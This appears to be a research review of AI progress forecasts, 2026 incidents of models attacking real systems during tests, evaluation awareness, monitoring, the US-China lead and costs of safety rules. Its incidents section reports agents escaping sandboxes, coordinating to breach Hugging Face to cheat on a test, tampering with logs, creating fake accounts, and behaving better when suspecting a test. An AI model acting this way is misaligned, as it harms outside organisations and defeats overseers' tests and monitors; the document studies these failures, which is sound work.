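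Todd thinks one cause was a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and an equal step from 10% may take it to 20%, not 12%. People who projected scores by adding points were bound to underestimate progress. Many, including Todd, had also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to fade.

The optimists fare worse in an unsigned public tracker, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By mid-August 2026, it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses. Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years.

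The two scorecards conflict less than they seem. The tracker logs the most prominent claims, which tend to be the boldest, and five is a very small sample. Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts of test results and revenue. AI can pass a test years before it replaces the people who do the job, as the example of radiologists shows. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. That is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's abilities will run well ahead of their use.

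One small group has forecast the speed of AI in more detail and with more success than most. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, published a forecast of the next five years, written as a history. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That judgment isn't independent, because the blog's author helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027.

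Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), of the AI Futures Project, graded that scenario too, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was much closer than the typical expert forecast. It underestimated how much AI companies would earn, predicting that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

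Their forecasts have since moved sharply earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their estimates slightly earlier and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, the group moved them earlier again, by much more.

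In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own model, even with the most aggressive forecaster's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

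The update deserves attention because of the group's record, but the way the group reached it calls for caution. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and three times, and the share it attributed to AI was a guess. The forecasters published in a hurry, warned that there might be errors, and had not worked out why their model had failed. They tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these extend recent trends and would all be wrong if those trends changed. The group was right to revise its forecast in response to evidence, but after such a large shift in three months, it may well have to revise it again.

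### Why speed is not danger

The people who expected fast progress have earned some trust about dates, but not about catastrophe, because none of their predictions that came true was about danger. Rapid progress is only the first of the five premises in the argument for loss of control. The AI Futures Project, which says companies are not on track to align the systems it forecasts, would still like readers to extend that trust to views on catastrophe.

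The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a median estimate of 0.12%. If a sceptic with that estimate had thought fast progress was 50% likely and that all of the danger depended on it, learning for certain that progress is fast would double the estimate to 0.24%. To reach the worried group's 20%, the sceptic would also have to change their mind about what a very capable system would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores contain little information about either.

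This arithmetic makes some sceptics' case look stronger than it is, because it treats the premises as independent. LeCun is confident that engineers will fix each problem in turn, but they need time to do it, and he expected them to have at least a decade. Faster progress leaves them less time, which weakens his argument. It does much less to weaken the view that AI lacks any drive to resist people, or that operators will keep it away from anything important.

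Individuals' judgements about the speed of AI progress are not reliably linked to their judgements about its danger either. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was far too early, and he is among the most worried. Superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and are among the least worried. Their error is a reason to put less weight on their 0.38% estimate, but it does not show how much higher the figure should be. The leaders of the AI companies predicted the pace roughly correctly and disagree with one another about the risk.

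Forecasters can test beliefs about danger only through events that should come before a catastrophe. The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for such events. The most useful one they found was independent evaluators concluding by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning whether this happened would resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

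## What tests and incidents show about current models

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. These cases are some of the best evidence of how current models behave when a task goes wrong and nobody is watching. None was a permanent loss of control, because people could still switch the models off.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

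In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents taking part in one week. They divided the work and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said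 its products and customer data were unaffected.

The agents spent days attacking another company to cheat on the test, but the attack did not improve their scores. Although most of them already had the answers, some had read online that the scoring would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had reinforced cheating and partly to tasks that offered no safe way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents also picked up goals from one another. One hesitated because the attack was arguably unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

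People also made mistakes. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it wraps around ChatGPT could make such behaviour over 100 times less likely.

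Those findings suggest that known precautions could have prevented this attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Anthropic's four incidents

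After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. In each case, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise and told the model it had no internet access. A configuration error in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Damage | What Anthropic thinks went wrong |
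|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model entered one security firm's live database | It explained away evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | Attacked nearby systems after its intended target shut down | It broke into one outsider's systems and downloaded files, then stopped when it recognised a real company | It checked whether the internet was real but misread the results |
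| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | It downloaded user records and altered some | It knew the company was real but assumed it had permission |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine | It changed settings and read one person's private information | It tried eight times to quit, but a fault prevented this |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation. By September Anthropic no longer relied on Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation. Its researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real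 in only 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live reliably stopped it. In another experiment, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier.

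Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to a convenient answer and had acted recklessly. The company found no sign in any of the four incidents that the models coordinated with others, hid what they were doing or pursued any goal outside the exercise. This differs in an important way from the Hugging Face attack, in which, according to Greenblatt, agents tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating accepted.

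One of Anthropic's decisions probably made the problem worse in Mythos 5. The company trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training, but also that their tests may not show when they have made it worse.

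### Incidents elsewhere

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Because AISI intended the model to have internet access, a configuration error cannot explain these actions. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted.

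AISI's figure of nine in 43 is about one in five. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Much of the gap is probably because AISI gave the model internet access, while Anthropic's figure includes every run in which a model could conceivably have obtained it. Mythos 5 also behaved unusually badly. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a model would do such things for an ordinary customer.

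*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the AISI exercise, the model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was worse.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Because four competing developers have been affected, the problem is unlikely to be specific to one company's training.

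METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including attempts to cover their tracks. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

### Models that recognise a test

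Anthropic's newer models do much better in tests. In November 2026, the company placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the two newer models is too small to matter.

Newer models showed a similar improvement in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. Anthropic gave its models a hacking exercise that they could not solve without going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In ordinary software tasks that required crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

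But a model will look safer than it is if it behaves better whenever it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looks for such suspicion in a model's internal activity as well as its words. It found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the test transcripts it examined for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

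Suppose Mythos 5.2 were just as inclined to break out as Mythos 5, but never did so when it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 43% of scenarios, it would still break out in roughly 22% of them, far more than the 3.1% Anthropic observed. Suspicion could explain the entire improvement only if it arose in about 92% of scenarios. That is possible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in a different test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But a model can consider that possibility without acting on it, so better training probably explains some of the improvement, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

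A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look more dangerous than it is. In the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. Shooting at opponents in a video game doesn't show that a person is willing to shoot anyone in real life. But Mythos 5 mistakenly drew the same conclusion on the real internet, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

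XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they notice they are being tested. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by the incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

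Developers also rely on monitoring models in use. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. When researchers ran one of Anthropic's monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

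### Software flaws and cryptography

A model that can break into a company by mistake can also do so on purpose if its user asks and its safeguards fail. Anthropic's models improved at hacking through the autumn. At the start of September, Mythos 5.1 was the strongest model Anthropic had released. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat it on every hacking test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, though Anthropic saw no indication that the newer model could develop new kinds of attack. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was even better at finding software flaws.

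Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's comparison. Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders therefore have perhaps half a year to prepare before an ability that appears in a closed model becomes available to anyone with the hardware.

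Cryptography may need more preparation for advances in AI. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods.

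Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. But the companies had expected to move their systems to the newer standards several years from now and will instead do so in the first half of 2027, which suggests more urgency. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Because they have not named the affected algorithms, outsiders cannot judge how soon someone else might find the same weaknesses.

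The discovery is strong evidence that AI can find flaws in systems that whole societies depend on. The people who found the weaknesses reported them, so it is not evidence of misuse. It also shows that pre-deployment testing is valuable, because the tests warned defenders before any customer had access to the models. That advantage depends on careful developers being the first to build models with this ability.

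### Precursors or accidents

Some researchers had criticised the laboratory evidence for misalignment before any of these incidents. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared studies of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, read human traits into animals and lacked a clear theory to test. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in the scheming studies, which often lacked proper control conditions and described models as if they had human beliefs and desires.

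Some of this applies to the evidence of 2026. The Mythos 5 incident was a single run, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But the replays with altered evidence are a form of control, and so is another experiment, in which Anthropic placed eight of its models in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack scenario. None of them attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. That comparison links cheating learned in training to this kind of attack without any claim about what the model believed or wanted.

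The simplest sceptical explanation is that people built bad test environments. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos made this argument about both companies' incidents. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar called the Hugging Face breach more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and thought that the outcome still depends on long-established security principles. LeCun makes much the same complaint about leaky sandboxes. Sceptics quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* add that the models were told to hack, and suspect that marketing played a part.

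Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if its contractor had isolated the tests as intended. It also calls them "valuable warning shots", a phrase OpenAI used for the possibility of loss-of-control incidents. A sandbox does not change what a model tries to do. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding flaws, containment becomes harder, and safety depends more on whether they would misuse a way out.

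The two readings overlap on much of what happened but lead to different predictions. If the incidents were mostly accidents of testing, such behaviour should be rare in ordinary work, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Anthropic expects it to be rare. After the first disclosures, it searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious. But in most of Anthropic's simulated software tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox without being asked to hack. Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how often their monitors detect similar behaviour among customers and how many tasks they monitored.

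Researchers could also give the models a clear way to stop. Anthropic replayed its internal research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target, but in only 40% of replays that began later, around the point where it had been debating whether the internet was real. Poor task design will be a more plausible explanation for the incidents if later models reliably quit when they can, and a much weaker one if more capable models carry on anyway.

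Researchers could also suppress a model's internal signs of suspecting a test, then repeat the test. If Mythos 5.2 still broke out in about 3% of scenarios, training would explain most of the improvement. If the rate rose towards Mythos 5's 39%, the improvement would largely be an ability to recognise tests.

The strongest evidence for the fear of losing control would be a model gathering access or resisting interruption for reasons unrelated to its task. Nothing in Anthropic's four incidents fits that description. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. But the group had formed to cheat on a test. Agents that kept such access after the test, or used it to stop people from shutting them down, would be much more worrying.

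## What safety rules cost and how large the American lead is

People who oppose safety rules because of China usually assume that the American lead is short and that the rules would use up much of it. Several groups have measured the lead, with estimates of about two to eight months for models released in 2026, but hardly anyone has measured what the rules cost.

### How to measure a lead in months

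Trump has put the American lead over China at about a year, and Sacks said in June that it was six to nine months. Researchers usually estimate it by scoring models on the same tests, finding the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score, and counting the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Beijing start-up Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

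By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so it looks short just after a Chinese release and long just before the next one. The initial lag would be 52 days if K3.1 Pro's release were dated to 23 October, when Moonshot began offering it through its own apps.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines many tests into one score using a statistical model borrowed from exam marking. The chance that AI model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where θ<sub>i</sub> is the AI model's ability, δ<sub>j</sub> is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. The Chinese model DeepSeek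 V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

According to an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
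| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's choice of tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

Sacks's range fits the CAISI figure and Epoch AI's long-run average. Trump's estimate of a one-year lead is within the historical range but longer than any 2026 measurement.

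### Why the answers differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro could be two months behind or eight, depending on the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests it came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, but both models answered nearly everything correctly, so those tests could not show much of a gap. On two tests with private questions, it trailed by 33 and 34 points. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers choose which results to advertise, and published questions may have been in a model's training data.

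CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so its results call for some caution. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and the private tests are harder to prepare for. Its estimate of eight months is probably closer to the truth about that model than DeepSeek's estimate of two. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, also got about two months for the same model, using an Artificial Analysis index. Raschka's estimates use a different index from the same firm, so they may also overrate Chinese models.

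A lead measured in months can also shrink while the gap in scores stays the same. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about eight points in early 2026. It had earlier found that the frontier gained 14 points a year, and at that speed an eight-point gap would equal a lead of nearly seven months, not four. The most likely reason for the difference is that American progress sped up. If so, a three-month lead in late 2026 may represent a larger advantage in ability than a three-month lead did in 2024.

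All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between the laboratories is the public gap, plus the time the American company holds back a finished model, minus the time the Chinese company holds back its own. If the American company waited four months and the Chinese company one, a public gap of three months would mean a private gap of six. Outsiders don't know how long either company actually waits. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography suggest that American companies have considerably more capable models than the ones they sell.

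The public gap matters to a factory choosing a model or a criminal downloading one, but a government worried about espionage or AI that speeds up AI research has more reason to care about the private gap.

### The Chinese models of 2026

The size of the lead also depends on which ability is measured. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Raschka's method puts the model 95 days behind at release.

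It was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It still outperformed GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

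Chinese companies then released only light, fast models until late October (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). When Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). China therefore seemed to have nearly caught up in October but to be falling behind by December.

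China leads in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than China's K3.1 Pro. Chinese models also compete on price. K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests. A safety rule that left the best American models a few months ahead would not change either fact.

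### The cost in money

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws apply their fuller requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). There seems to be no official or academic estimate of what either law costs such a company. In its fiscal analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature considered the state's own costs, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

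AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* describes how California's economists estimated the cost of a related duty, the risk assessments required under the state's privacy law. They assumed 120 hours of work per firm in the first year at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768.

A frontier developer would need far more time. The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document that a user generated with Claude, suggests 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year after that. Those numbers are little better than guesses, but they allow a rough calculation. At the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, 2,800 hours would cost about $282,000. That is 0.06% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, and about 0.0004% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by September.

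If the true cost were 100 times higher, because safety testing also takes engineers and computers, the smaller company would pay 5.6% of its revenue, which would hurt. Anthropic would pay 0.04%. Compliance would cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue only if the guess were more than 2,000 times too low.

The cost of the EU's duties for general-purpose models is just as uncertain. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is specific to general-purpose models. For a system that cost €1 billion, 17% would be €170 million, or 425 times the other estimate. The fixed sum is probably the better guide to the cost of paperwork, since a model trained on 100 times as many chips does not need a safety report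 that takes 100 times longer to write. Testing costs do rise with model size, because larger models cost more to run.

SB 53 is cheap to comply with partly because lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits. The audits would have started in 2030, and lawmakers removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. The law's low cost is therefore a poor guide to what stricter rules would cost. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and European rules are converging on similar methods, which should let companies reuse some of their compliance work.

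### Delay and lost ability

For the largest companies, delaying a release would cost much more than compliance staff. If Anthropic's next model would raise its revenue by 10%, a month's delay would cost it about $540 million, nearly 2,000 times the $282,000 estimate for RAISE. Neither state law makes developers wait for official permission before a release. Under a June executive order, developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is voluntary. A company could use those weeks to finish its own tests, which would shorten the real delay.

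Delaying a model's release hurts the developer's sales more than its research, because the developer can keep using the model to build its successor. The delay shortens the lead in released models but not necessarily the lead in models used internally, whereas a limit on training shortens both.

Safety measures can also make a model worse at something useful. Moonshot published a rare measurement of this when it released K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, even though nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It then had the model write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts,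 compared with 81% for the released version.

Moonshot's effort to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered its success rate by 9.5 percentage points, which doubled its failure rate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. This is a weak safeguard because anyone can download a model that succeeds at four in five of these attacks, and users with the right data could try to train the missing skill back in.

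The restrictions seem to have weakened the model's other abilities only slightly, but Moonshot published no comparison with the unrestricted version, so outsiders cannot confirm this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The hacking test was also Moonshot's own, so outsiders cannot check that result either.

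Moonshot said it did not want open-weight models to exceed the hacking ability of existing closed models. This modest promise counts against the claim that Chinese companies will give up nothing for safety. Three months earlier, British and American testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Chips and the other sources of the lead

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a United Nations scientific panel whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise. This five-to-one advantage has produced a lead of only months, partly because a follower can reach a given score with much less computing power than the first developer used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the computing power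 used for OpenAI's GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference of about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

The American government tightened its chip controls in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without having to import them. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost all access to rented chips abroad, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now.

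Suppose Moonshot releases a major model every six months, each two months behind when it comes out. Its lag then grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. If it releases one only once a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. In this example, the chip rule would have added three months to the average American lead, three times what the United States would lose by delaying every release by a month.

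This is close to the largest effect the rule could have through Moonshot's schedule alone. The estimate assumes that Moonshot loses all access and that no other Chinese company releases a better model first. Moonshot also has a commercial reason to stress the harm. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that each model would still be only two months behind at release, which may be too generous to a company with fewer chips. Even if the true effect is a third as large, it would offset a month's delay for testing.

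Chinese companies may also catch up by distilling American models, which American companies have complained about and tried to block. 佘 presents K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies strengthened their defences. The release shows that the defences failed to stop progress, but not how much distillation contributed, since some attempts may have got through.

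### What a pause would cost

No government has ordered a pause in frontier training, so nobody has measured how one would affect competitiveness. The effect depends heavily on which estimate of the American lead is right. Suppose every American company stopped for six months while Chinese companies continued at the same speed. The United States would end up three months behind if its lead is three months, as Raschka estimates, but would still be two months ahead if its lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates.

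Both results assume that Chinese progress is independent of American progress. If Chinese companies rely on American models to learn which methods work, or train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a pause would slow them down too. American companies would also keep their computers during the pause and might regain the lead quickly. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, a company that stopped for six months could lose more than six months of progress, because its rival would be accelerating. None of the published measurements of the lead can show which effect is larger.

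The effect of existing rules is also uncertain. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and American progress accelerated that year, so the law has plainly not crippled the industry. But nobody can observe how fast companies would have moved without it. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many days each release waited for a legally required step, and how many staff and how much computing power they moved from research to compliance. Anthropic's training delay in November could also be informative if the company disclosed how far the delay set back its next model.

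## Weighing catastrophe against growth and rivalry in formal models

Even if a government knew exactly how many months a safety rule would take off its lead, it would still have to decide whether the added safety was worth it. Economists have built models of this choice, but the probabilities in them are mostly assumptions, so the models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for choosing a policy.

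### How much risk growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He gives death a value of zero, and gives a year of life at consumption *c* the value

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The constant ū makes life better than death. Jones chooses it to match standard American estimates, which value a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what the average person consumes in it.

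A single-period example shows why the curvature of the utility function *u* matters so much. In it, consumption today is 1, and life at that level has utility u(1) = 6. AI either kills everyone, with probability *p*, or multiplies consumption by ten. The gamble breaks even when (1 − *p*) × u(10) = 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/u(10). The table shows the results alongside those in the 2023 working-paper version of Jones's article, where AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year.

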